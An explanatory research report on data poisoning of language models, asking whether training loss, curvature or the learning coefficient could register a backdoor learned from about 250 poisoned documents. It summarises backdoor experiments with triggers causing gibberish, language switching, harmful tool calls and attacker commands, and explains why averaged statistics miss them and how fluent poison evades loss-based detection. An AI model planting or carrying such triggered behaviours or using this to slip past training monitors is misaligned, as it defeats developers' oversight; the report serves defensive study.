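# Whether whole-model training statistics can register a behavior learned from a tiny fraction of the data

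## Training statistics, planted triggers and the fraction of data involved

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts gradually to improve its predictions. Developers monitor training by plotting a few summary statistics. Experiments since 2024 have found that a model can also learn a hidden behavior during training from a few hundred documents among many millions. The question is whether someone watching the plots would notice.

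No known study has tracked all of these statistics at the smallest amounts of poisoned data that can plant a trigger. Any answer therefore has to combine mathematics, measurements from other settings and some extrapolation, and it matters which of these a claim rests on.

### What developers can plot

At each training step, the model receives a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. Developers compute training loss on the text the model is learning from and held-out loss on text they have set aside. A model that only memorizes will do well on the training text and badly on the held-out text. Because both losses are averages, a handful of odd documents among millions has very little effect on them.

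Each weight also has a slope, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient is the vector of all these slopes, and its length, the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the loss on the current batch is to small changes in the weights. The update norm is the size of the change actually made to the weights.

If the loss is the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights, the gradient is the slope at the current point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature, or how sharply the ground bends in a given direction. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too many to store in full. Researchers instead estimate summaries of it, such as its largest eigenvalues (the curvature in the most sharply bending directions) or its trace (the curvature added up over all directions).

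The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same behavior. It measures how quickly the loss rises around a trained solution across all directions together, including flat directions along which the loss on ordinary data hardly changes. Researchers interpret a higher value as a sign of a more complex solution.

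Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can later use them to compute the loss, the curvature or the LLC. These are whole-model statistics. Each is one number or one spectrum that covers every parameter or an average of the data. A targeted statistic covers only chosen examples, a chosen slice of data or one direction in weight space. Some researchers hope that an abrupt change in whole-model statistics could warn them that a model is acquiring a dangerous disposition before any behavioral test detects it.

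### Backdoors as test cases

Researchers use planted backdoors as test cases because, if a dangerous disposition arose by itself, they would not know when it appeared or which documents produced it. A backdoor is a simpler behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. The training documents that produce it are called poisoned documents, and the poison fraction is their share of all training documents or tokens.

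An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows what the behavior is, which documents carry it and roughly when they appeared in training. At any checkpoint, the experimenter can add the trigger to a few hundred prompts and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the behavior. A backdoor resembles a hidden disposition in that the model should behave like any other model of its kind when the trigger is absent. But most planted backdoors tie a trigger to one fairly crude output, while a general tendency to deceive, for example, might well involve much more of the network.

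A whole-model statistic averages over data or parameters that a backdoor does not touch, which dilutes the backdoor's effect on it. Even two clean runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data) end with slightly different values. Whether the diluted effect is detectable therefore depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the shift that a behavior causes in a statistic divided by the standard deviation of that statistic when the behavior is absent.

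Earlier work on poisoning measured the dose as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The fourth, which tried to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not. The simplest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, persisted even at 0.001%. Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, a given percentage was always the same amount of poison, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the amount.

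### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents separately from their fraction of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models.

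The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger, which can be tested in a pretrained model without any chatbot training. The team had each model continue 300 held-out texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens are on average, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for random strings. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

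With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. With only 100, it failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model's training data therefore had about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

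The poisoned share of the data therefore varied more than twentyfold with little effect on the outcome, and whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents. The half-size and double-size datasets support the same reading. Model size stayed fixed in those runs, and the backdoor still took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents, so the result cannot be explained by larger models learning more from each example and happening to offset the extra clean text. This is a concern for monitoring because the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as training sets grow, while their share of the data keeps falling.

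The study also tracked the backdoor during training, and Anthropic, an AI company that helped run the study, published the curves in a plain-language account. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes show almost no backdoor effect for the first fifth of training, then a steep rise at nearly the same time, between about 25% and 55% of the run. With 250, the rise comes later and is less uniform across models. It starts at about 45% of the run in the 2-billion-parameter model, at 55% to 60% in the two largest, and only at about 75% in the smallest, which ends with a weaker effect than the others. The curves line up better when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen. The two largest models begin to change after roughly 100 to 125 of these documents, which is consistent with the backdoor failing in runs that contained only 100.

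Although the onset looks abrupt on those plots, the largest model, with 250 poisoned documents, took at least a quarter of its training to go from no visible effect to a strong one. A quarter of its training is 65 billion tokens, which included only about 60 more poisoned documents. A statistic that averages over everything the model reads would have to register the change those 60 documents caused while the model was also learning many other things.

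The perplexity curves for prompts without the trigger stay flat and low throughout. They are the closest thing in the study to a general check of the model, and they show no sign of the planted behavior. But they are weak evidence about the loss, because the perplexity of 300 generated continuations is noisy and a tiny shift in the average would be invisible on an axis that covers jumps of several hundred.

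### Packing, fading and fine-tuning

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other mixtures by resuming the training of Pythia, an open family of models whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints and everything needed to continue from them. The team started with the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its pretraining and planted a different behavior, switching from English to German after the trigger. Depending on the run, poisoned samples appeared in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples showed much the same attack success across overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%.

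Packing did make some difference, as the model needed more poisoned samples in total when more of them shared a batch. The authors hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many samples on one step. The effect appeared only at densities they would not expect in a realistic attack.

If they are right, scattering poisoned samples across batches makes monitoring harder in two ways. The model learns the behavior from fewer poisoned samples, and each batch is almost entirely clean. An unusual gradient norm should be easiest to spot in a batch that is half poison, though the paper doesn't measure this.

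In a separate test, the stage of pretraining made little difference. The team took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through, halfway through and very near the end of Pythia's pretraining, and trained each on a few batches of only poisoned data at the same learning rate, the setting that scales the size of each training step. All three acquired a strong backdoor after four batches.

The team then continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps after the attack had reached near-perfect success. The backdoor faded slowly, at different speeds for different mixtures. With only three mixtures to compare, the team declined to say what determines the speed. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two.

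In a further run, five batches of poisoned data near the end of a 143,000-batch pretraining schedule left a backdoor in the model. During the clean training that followed, the backdoor decayed approximately logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model also soon stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by guessing. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean original.

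Fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining, gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the requests included the trigger. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Across the same range of dataset sizes, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success.

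The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly, but not exactly, constant. When the researchers fitted equations to their results, the fine-tuning data suggested that this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth in practice. The pretraining data suggested no dependence on dataset size. The researchers warn that other equations would fit about as well. The number also depends on how the model is trained. On a GPT-3.5-turbo dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning-rate setting sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% attack success from 90 to 20. Data order also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning and enough clean examples followed, attack success fell to nearly zero.

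An appendix reports a small test that bears on whether general performance can reveal poison. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original Llama model answered 95% correctly. That fell to 50% after fine-tuning without poison and to 75% after fine-tuning with it. The authors think the poisoned mixture may have done less damage because it was more varied. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, and poison made up a tenth of the data, so the numbers deserve little weight. But the score changed a lot for reasons unconnected with the backdoor, and the poisoned model scored higher than the one fine-tuned without poison.

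### What the study did not measure

These experiments tested simple behaviors, producing gibberish and switching languages, which are easy to teach and score. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviors such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

The study tested its backdoors against only a small simulation of post-training, not a realistic version. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, and attack success dropped almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought attack success below 30%. This fine-tuning directly targeted the planted behavior, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could not do as precisely.

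Souly and colleagues report attack success, the perplexity of generated text and benchmark accuracy. They do not report training loss, held-out loss, gradient norms, curvature or the LLC in either the main text or the appendices. The study shows that a model can learn a behavior when about two parts in a million of its training data are poisoned, but not whether any whole-model statistic changed when it did.

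Even complete training logs would include no strictly clean runs from which to estimate the ordinary spread of each statistic, because all 72 models had at least 100 poisoned documents in their data. The runs with 100 poisoned documents, where the backdoor failed, might serve as a substitute, but with three seeds per combination the estimate would be rough.

### Harder behaviors, larger doses

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend the work to agents, models that issue commands and use software tools as well as writing text. One of them also examines the loss directly. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to add a harmful tool call alongside the legitimate one whenever a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 runs, and counted a backdoor as installed when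 attack success reached 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples upward, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poison fraction. Here too, installation depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their fraction, though it took several times as many as for gibberish.

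Near that boundary, the random seed strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. At one combination of poisoned and benign data, four runs that differed only in their seed finished with training losses within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

This is among the most direct evidence in these studies, and dilution cannot explain it. Near the boundary, poisoned examples made up roughly a fifth to a half of the training data, thousands of times the share in the pretraining experiments. The scoring method may explain the result, though the paper does not test this. The team had the model pick its most probable token at every point, so the extra tool call never appears if it is slightly less probable than stopping, and appears nearly every time if it is slightly more probable. A small difference in probability at one token can then determine whether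 the backdoor works while barely changing an average over thousands of tokens.

This result covers one combination of data and only the loss at the end of training. It shows that the loss failed to separate a strong backdoor from a weak one. All four runs contained the same poison, so the result doesn't show whether the loss would separate a poisoned run from a clean one. In this setting it easily could, given how much of the data would differ.

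In the same sweep, when benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors were almost inactive on prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 were, and the rest also affected ordinary use. The benign examples train the model not to show the behavior when the trigger is absent. A backdoor planted with a few hundred documents among millions would therefore probably stay almost inactive without its trigger, although these fine-tuning runs did not test proportions close to that.

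Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could make an agent run an attacker's command even after a complete and clean post-training pipeline. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

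Small doses were far less effective. The table gives the share of prompts on which the less effective trigger worked after all post-training, using the same generous count. Each figure comes from a single run. A mark shows where the team tested only the more effective trigger.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% (other trigger) |
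| 2,500 | 0.1% | 0% (other trigger) | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The 250 documents that are enough for gibberish had no measurable effect here. The 1.4% at 2,500 documents corresponds to 0.07% of individual attempts, and twenty times as many documents did no better in the same model, so this result is not good evidence of a threshold. The bottom row also does not seem to fit a rule in which the document count alone determines the outcome, though noise may explain that. At the 0.1% dose, where the team did train three seeds, results for this trigger in the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Even so, the number of documents needed probably depends heavily on the behavior and on how much later training it has to survive. The figure of 250 comes from a simple behavior that the experimenters tested directly after pretraining.

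Standard benchmarks again did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Hu and colleagues do not report curvature, gradient norms or the LLC.

Their stage-by-stage results also reveal a problem with using attack success to check a training statistic. Straight after pretraining, the weaker trigger worked on only 0.4% of prompts in the largest model at the 0.1% dose. After the first stage of clean post-training, it worked on 13.1%. With the stronger trigger, the average across three seeds rose from 30% to 92%, and one seed was at only 1.3% before post-training. No poison was added after pretraining, so the model must already have carried the association in its weights. They attribute the low initial rates to the model not yet having learned the conversational format used in the test. Checking a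 training statistic against attack success at a pretraining checkpoint could therefore lead someone to record the behavior as absent when the model has already learned it.

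## How averaging shrinks a rare behavior's effect on the loss

The mean loss is the simplest whole-model statistic, and basic arithmetic shows how much it dilutes a backdoor's effect. The calculation requires the spread of the loss across documents, which Souly and colleagues do not report, so the numbers below combine their published counts with assumptions.

### The formula

Suppose a training set contains N documents of equal length, of which k are poisoned. Give each document one loss, the average over its tokens. Now let the model learn the backdoor and nothing else, so that the loss on each poisoned document falls by Δ and every other loss stays where it was. The total falls by kΔ, and dividing by N gives the fall in the mean:

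shift in mean loss = (k/N) × Δ

Whether anyone could see this shift depends on how much the mean varies for other reasons. The mildest of these is the luck of the draw. A page of legal boilerplate is easy to predict and a table of part numbers is hard, so a different sample of documents would have a slightly different mean. Write σ for the standard deviation of the document losses. If the documents are independent, their deviations partly cancel, and the mean of N of them has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

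(kΔ/N) ÷ (σ/√N) = kΔ / (σ√N)

If the number of poisoned documents k is fixed, the ratio falls as 1/√N. If the poison fraction p is fixed instead, the ratio is p√N × Δ/σ, which rises as the dataset grows. Monitoring therefore gets harder with scale if the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant, although anyone who thinks of poison as a percentage will expect it to get easier.

### The 13-billion-parameter run

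The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and its 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If ordinary documents have the same average length, N is about 155 million. If learning the backdoor lowers the loss on each poisoned document by ten standard deviations, then Δ/σ = 10 and the ratio is 250 × 10 / √155,000,000, or about 0.20. Chance alone would lower the mean by at least that much in about 42% of clean samples. A common rule of thumb is to treat a shift as real only if the ratio is at least about 3. Reaching 3 here would take about 3,700 poisoned documents, roughly fifteen times the number needed to teach the backdoor.

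For the 600-million-parameter model, N is about 7.1 million and the ratio is 0.94. Both models learned the backdoor, but its effect on the mean loss is almost five times smaller in the larger one.

A fall of ten standard deviations (σ) in the loss on a poisoned document is probably an overestimate. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict these draws better than chance, so each adds an average of at least 12.2 nats to the loss (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). An average document has 650 draws, so learning cannot remove roughly 7,900 nats of its loss. The models' own tokenizer evidently splits the gibberish more finely, into most of the document's 1,680 tokens, which makes the unavoidable loss nearly 5 nats per token.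 A model of this size has a loss of about 2 nats per token on ordinary web text. If σ is half a nat per token, a fall of ten σ is 5 nats, so the loss must have started near 10 nats per token. An unpoisoned model's loss would probably be lower than that, because after a few dozen random tokens it begins to assign more probability to further random tokens. Most of the reduction in loss from learning the backdoor would then come from the first few tokens after the trigger, and averaging over the rest of the document dilutes even that.

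The training-loss curve that developers plot would show an even smaller effect. The model trains on each document once, and the loss is recorded before the model learns from it, so a poisoned document can show a lower loss only if it arrives after the backdoor has begun to form. In the 13-billion-parameter run, more than a hundred of the 250 poisoned documents came before that point, which cuts the ratio to about 0.12 even if all the rest show the full drop. Recomputing the loss on the whole training set at a finished checkpoint would avoid this problem but would take roughly a third as much compute as the original run.

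### Batches, held-out text and triggered prompts

Looking at one batch at a time helps only a little. If a batch of 1,000 documents includes one poisoned document, the ratio is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3. (This batch size is realistic, since the Pythia experiments used batches of 1,024 sequences.) More than a third of entirely clean batches would deviate at least as much in the same direction. About 250 of the run's roughly 155,000 batches contain any poison.

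If a set contains only triggered prompts, the mean over m prompts shifts by the full Δ, the noise is σ/√m, and the ratio is √m × Δ/σ. Under the same assumption, a single prompt gives a ratio of 10. If the effect were half a standard deviation, 36 prompts would be enough for a ratio of 3. Souly and colleagues used 300, enough for an effect of 0.17σ to give a ratio of about 3. But building such a set requires knowing the trigger.

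Held-out text without the trigger gives no direct signal of the backdoor. In such a set k is zero, so the backdoor contributes nothing to the mean loss, regardless of the set's size. Adding more text makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't change the mean itself. Drawing the held-out set at random from the same poisoned source would help little, since a sample of 100,000 documents would include a poisoned one only about 15% of the time.

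### Odd documents, learned behavior and side effects

A change in the loss can mean that the data contains odd documents, that the model has learned what they teach, or that learning it has disrupted how the model handles clean text. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The loss on gibberish documents is far above average before the model has learned anything from them and, by the estimate above, stays well above average afterwards. A detector that reacts to unusually high losses could therefore flag poison as readily in the runs with 100 poisoned documents, where no backdoor formed, as in the runs with 250. It would be useful for finding suspicious data, but not for determining what the model had learned from that data.

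The reverse case, in which the documents look normal and the model learns from them, comes from research on proving that a developer trained on someone's text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote fluent documents about an invented dessert, Heritage Pie, and gave it attributes such as coming from Argentina. The documents' losses and word patterns closely matched those of ordinary training text. The team mixed them into 100 million tokens and trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch. They then compared each model's loss on the planted facts with its loss on 1,000 control versions that swapped in other attributes, such as France for Argentina. With 256 or more planted documents, less than 0.1% of the data, the loss on the planted version was significantly lower at every document length they tried.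 A model that had never read about Heritage Pie would not be expected to have a lower loss on the planted version than on the controls, so the team could use the controls to measure chance variation without training a clean model for comparison.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) had earlier used the same logic with random strings in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The owner of a text collection picks one string at random, appends it to many documents, and later checks whether a model's loss on that string is lower than on strings the owner could have picked but didn't. In models trained on 100 million tokens, the signal grew quickly with the number of marked documents and then leveled off at around 200, since the loss on a string cannot fall below zero. The team also used hashes, the random-looking strings that software uses to identify files, as natural watermarks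 in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that had occurred at least 90 times in the training data. These tests measure the loss only on the string itself, so they can pick up an effect that an average over the whole dataset would hide.

The dilution formula assumes that Δ stays the same as N grows. Cui and colleagues found a weaker signal when they enlarged the dataset up to tenfold and kept the model size fixed. Wei and colleagues found the same for random strings, though the signal stayed strong if the model grew along with the data. Souly and colleagues saw little change in their backdoor at fixed model size, but they varied the dataset size only fourfold. If Δ shrinks as N grows, the signal-to-noise ratio falls faster than 1/√N. A backdoor can still work in that case, because a behavior may need only a certain strength to appear, and the loss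 can vary a good deal while the behavior stays above that level.

A held-out set without the trigger could register a backdoor only through side effects on clean text. If learning the backdoor changes the loss on every clean document by a small amount δ, the ratio over M clean documents is √M × δ/σ, which grows with the size of the set. In the 13-billion-parameter case, a δ of only about 0.000016σ would move the overall mean as much as the direct effect on the 250 poisoned documents. For the ratio to reach 3, δ would have to be about 0.00024σ over all 155 million documents, or about 0.01σ over a more practical set of 100,000.

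No one has measured δ for these models. The nearest evidence is a benchmark comparison between the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues poisoned and the clean original. The largest difference was one percentage point, on a logic test called LogiQA, but when the team re-ran the clean model, its score differed from the published figure by 1.5 points. A smaller side effect may exist, but benchmark scores are far too coarse to show it. The clearest disturbance was the model's temporary response to near-copies of the trigger, and a random sample of web text would contain almost none of those.

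Even a real δ would be hard to interpret, because almost anything that changes during training affects the loss on clean text. Someone monitoring the loss would need to know what it would have been without a backdoor before attributing a shift to one.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The calculations so far treat differences in difficulty between documents as noise. A developer can remove much of this noise by scoring the same documents at two checkpoints and subtracting the losses. A hard document is usually hard at both, so its difficulty mostly cancels. If the two sets of losses have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the differences is σ√(2(1−ρ)). With a correlation of 0.995, that is a tenth of σ, and the ratio for the 13-billion-parameter case rises from 0.2 to 2. A high enough correlation would take it past 3. The 0.995 is only an illustration, because nobody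 has published the correlation for these runs, but the gain could be large.

The difference left after the subtraction is mostly ordinary learning. Between two checkpoints the model gets better at nearly everything, so the mean loss falls for reasons unrelated to the poison. The backdoor's share of the fall is (k/N)Δ, or about 0.000016σ, which is 0.000008 nats per token if σ is half a nat. An ordinary improvement of one thousandth of a nat, which would look like a flat line on most plots, is more than a hundred times as large. To attribute any of the fall to a backdoor, a developer would have to predict the ordinary improvement to within a few millionths of a nat.

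In principle, a second model trained on the same data without the poisoned documents could show what loss to expect without them. But the poison's effect would then have to be distinguished from the ordinary variation between training runs. Someone monitoring a real training run also couldn't train this second model, because they wouldn't know which documents to leave out.

Examining how much each document's loss changed between the two checkpoints is more promising than averaging the changes. The 250 documents would stand out if their losses fell much more than the rest. Any other small group of documents that the model learned to predict in that interval, such as pages that share a template or files in an obscure programming language, would stand out too. The comparison could therefore show that the model had learned something rare, but someone would still have to find out whether it was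 harmful.

### Detecting effects that are rare but strong

A backdoor may affect the loss rarely but strongly, and averaging discards that information. A developer who kept all 155 million losses separate could instead look for an excess of extreme values. Statisticians have worked out how small an effect any such test could detect.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, set up the problem with n independent scores. In the clean case, every score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the other case, a small fraction ε of the scores have mean μ instead. For document losses, a score is the distance of a loss from the clean average in units of σ, and μ is the excess loss of a poisoned document in the same units. They write the two unknowns as powers and logarithms of n:

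ε = n^(−β)  and  μ = √(2r ln n)

The exponent β measures rarity. At β = 1/2, √n scores are affected, and at β = 1, one is. The number r measures strength. At r = 1, an affected score is about as large as the highest score expected by chance among n clean ones.

When β is above 1/2, the affected scores are too few to show up in a sum over all n. Donoho and Jin prove this for Fisher's method, a classical test that adds up the logarithms of all the p-values (the p-value of a score is the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as high). In the range of effects they study, Fisher's method cannot separate the two cases however large n becomes. Other tests can, provided that r exceeds a threshold that depends on β:

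- r > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1−β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

Donoho and Jin credit this detection boundary to earlier work by the statistician Yuri Ingster. As n grows, the best possible test makes fewer errors above the boundary, while every test eventually does no better than guessing below it.

The best possible test requires ε and μ, which a monitor would not know in advance. Donoho and Jin show that a simpler procedure, higher criticism, succeeds everywhere above the boundary without that knowledge. The name comes from John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and found 11 results significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance. Tukey's statistic measures the difference between the share of significant results and the share expected by chance, in standard deviations. For the psychologist, it is −0.43.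 Higher criticism computes this statistic at every significance level up to some limit and takes the largest value, so it can detect an excess of moderately high scores or of very high ones without anyone choosing the cutoff beforehand.

For 250 documents among 155 million, β is about 0.71. This puts the boundary at r = 0.21, or an effect of about 2.8σ. For the mean, an effect of about 50σ gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1. The table shows how the two requirements grow with the dataset. All the figures are calculated assuming 250 poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens per document and normally distributed losses. The last column is an extrapolation, because no one has tested whether 250 documents are enough at that size.

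| | 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7.1 million | 155 million | 8.9 billion |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean if Δ = 10σ | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Effect needed for a ratio of 1 in the mean | 11σ | 50σ | 378σ |
| Rarity exponent β | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Detection boundary for document-level tests | 2.2σ | 2.8σ | 3.4σ |

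When the dataset is more than a thousand times larger, an effect must be 35 times larger to be detected in the mean. The detection boundary for tests that examine documents separately rises by only about 50%.

The boundary describes the limit as n grows indefinitely, and 155 million documents are too few to reach that limit. With an effect of exactly 2.8σ, the best single cutoff would show an excess of only about half a standard deviation. With an effect of 4σ, about 17 poisoned documents would exceed a cutoff of 5.5σ, compared with about three clean ones by chance, which is a clear excess. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed close to the boundary can be enormous. In one of their examples, which lies above the boundary, the expected signal is still below the typical chance level at n = 10 billion.

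*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) tests higher criticism on simulated sets of a million scores. The method clearly separates sets in which 1,000 scores have an effect of 2σ from sets with no affected scores. But 1,000 is the square root of a million, which makes this the least sparse case the theory covers, and the effect would already shift the plain mean by twice its standard error. The 250 poisoned documents are much sparser, at about one-fiftieth of the square root of 155 million, so results like this one should not be applied directly to them.

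Higher criticism detects odd documents when applied to the losses at one checkpoint. Detecting a learned behavior would mean applying it to the drop in each document's loss between two checkpoints, which is complicated because the losses on clean documents also drop by differing amounts. Both uses rely on the losses of individual examples, so neither is a whole-model statistic.

### How well the assumptions hold

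Real document losses are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, because the web contains encoded images, lists of serial numbers and pages of corrupted text, all of which a model predicts badly. Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper covers a family of distributions with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common. For the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, the threshold for r doubles to 2(β − 1/2). In the 13-billion-parameter case, the boundary rises from 2.8σ to about 5.5σ. A cruder test that uses only the highest loss does almost as well as higher criticism when losses are normal, but with Laplace tails it needs an effect of about 9.4σ, only just below the assumed 10σ.

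Suppose that one in a thousand clean documents is as odd as the gibberish. That makes 155,000 such documents, and their number would vary from one sample of the web to another with a standard deviation of about 390, more than the 250 documents that the attacker adds. For the addition to stand out by three standard deviations, equally odd documents would have to make up less than about one in 22,000 of the clean data, and the developer would have to know that rate accurately.

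*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory to much more general distributions and shows that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. In practice, though, valid p-values still require finding the clean distribution. Donoho and Jin's review shows how much this matters when it applies higher criticism to gene activity in two types of leukemia. Assuming that the clean scores were normal gave a p-value of about 0.00005, while estimating their distribution by shuffling the data gave about 0.01. Both are significant by ordinary standards, but they differ by a factor of 200, and a monitor that tested hundreds of checkpoints would raise far too many false alarms if its p-values were that far off.

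We can estimate the clean distribution when we have plenty of trustworthy reference text. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes a method for finding a few human-edited sentences in an article that a language model wrote. The method computes each sentence's loss under a second model, converts the losses to p-values using known machine-written articles of the same kind, and combines the p-values with higher criticism. Web-scale pretraining data has no comparable reference, because a sample large enough to show how often clean text is very strange could itself contain poison.

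The attacker can also use poison that looks like ordinary text. All the calculations above assume that poisoned documents have a large effect, which is reasonable for gibberish. Documents like those about Heritage Pie have losses close to the average, so μ is near zero and a search for high losses would fail at any dataset size. Learning from fluent documents may also produce a smaller Δ, since most of their words were already predictable. At Δ = 0.5σ, the ratio for the mean in the 13-billion-parameter case is 0.01. The watermark documents teach a fact instead of a triggered behavior, so they show only that text can blend in and still be learned. Some backdoor behaviors might be harder to disguise.

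The last assumption is that documents are independent. Near-copies and pages from the same site have similar losses, so 155 million documents carry less information than 155 million independent ones would. According to Donoho and Jin's review, Hall and Jin found that plain higher criticism can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated. They developed a version that exploits the correlations, but using it requires knowing the correlations or estimating them accurately.

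The more serious dependence for the mean comes from the model itself. All the losses at a checkpoint come from the same weights. A clean run with another random seed would end with different weights, which would shift many of the losses together, and averaging does not cancel a shared shift. If losses on different documents have an average correlation across runs of just one in a million, the standard deviation of their mean cannot fall below a thousandth of σ, however many documents are averaged. That alone would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.20 to about 0.016.

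## Why curvature and the learning coefficient are diluted as well

Curvature might reveal a backdoor that the mean loss does not, because a spectrum contains many numbers instead of one. If learning the backdoor created one very sharp direction in weight space, that direction might produce its own eigenvalue, even if the average loss barely changed.

### The Hessian as a mixture

The training loss is an average over documents, so it splits into a clean part with share 1−p and a poisoned part with share p. Differentiating twice keeps those shares. At any fixed setting of the weights,

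H = (1−p)H_clean + pH_trigger

where H_clean is the Hessian of the average loss on clean documents and H_trigger is the Hessian of the average loss on poisoned ones. In the 13-billion-parameter run, p is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, whether it counts documents or tokens.

The trace splits in the same way. If poisoned documents have R times the total curvature of clean ones, they change the trace by a fraction p(R−1). With R = 100, the change is 0.016%. A 1% change would require R to be about 6,200.

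Researchers usually have to estimate the trace by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors and averaging the results, which adds noise. If the curvature is spread evenly over r directions, m random vectors give a relative error of about √(2/(mr)). With 1,000 directions and 100 vectors, the error is about 0.45%, nearly thirty times the shift. Using the same vectors at two checkpoints would cancel some of this error, but ordinary learning would still change the trace between them.

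R may also be highest before the model has fully learned the backdoor. When a model makes a yes-or-no prediction with probability q, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is q(1−q), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. A backdoor with one fixed output could therefore lose most of its curvature as the model becomes confident. A backdoor that outputs gibberish would not lose curvature this way, because no model can become confident about the next random token.

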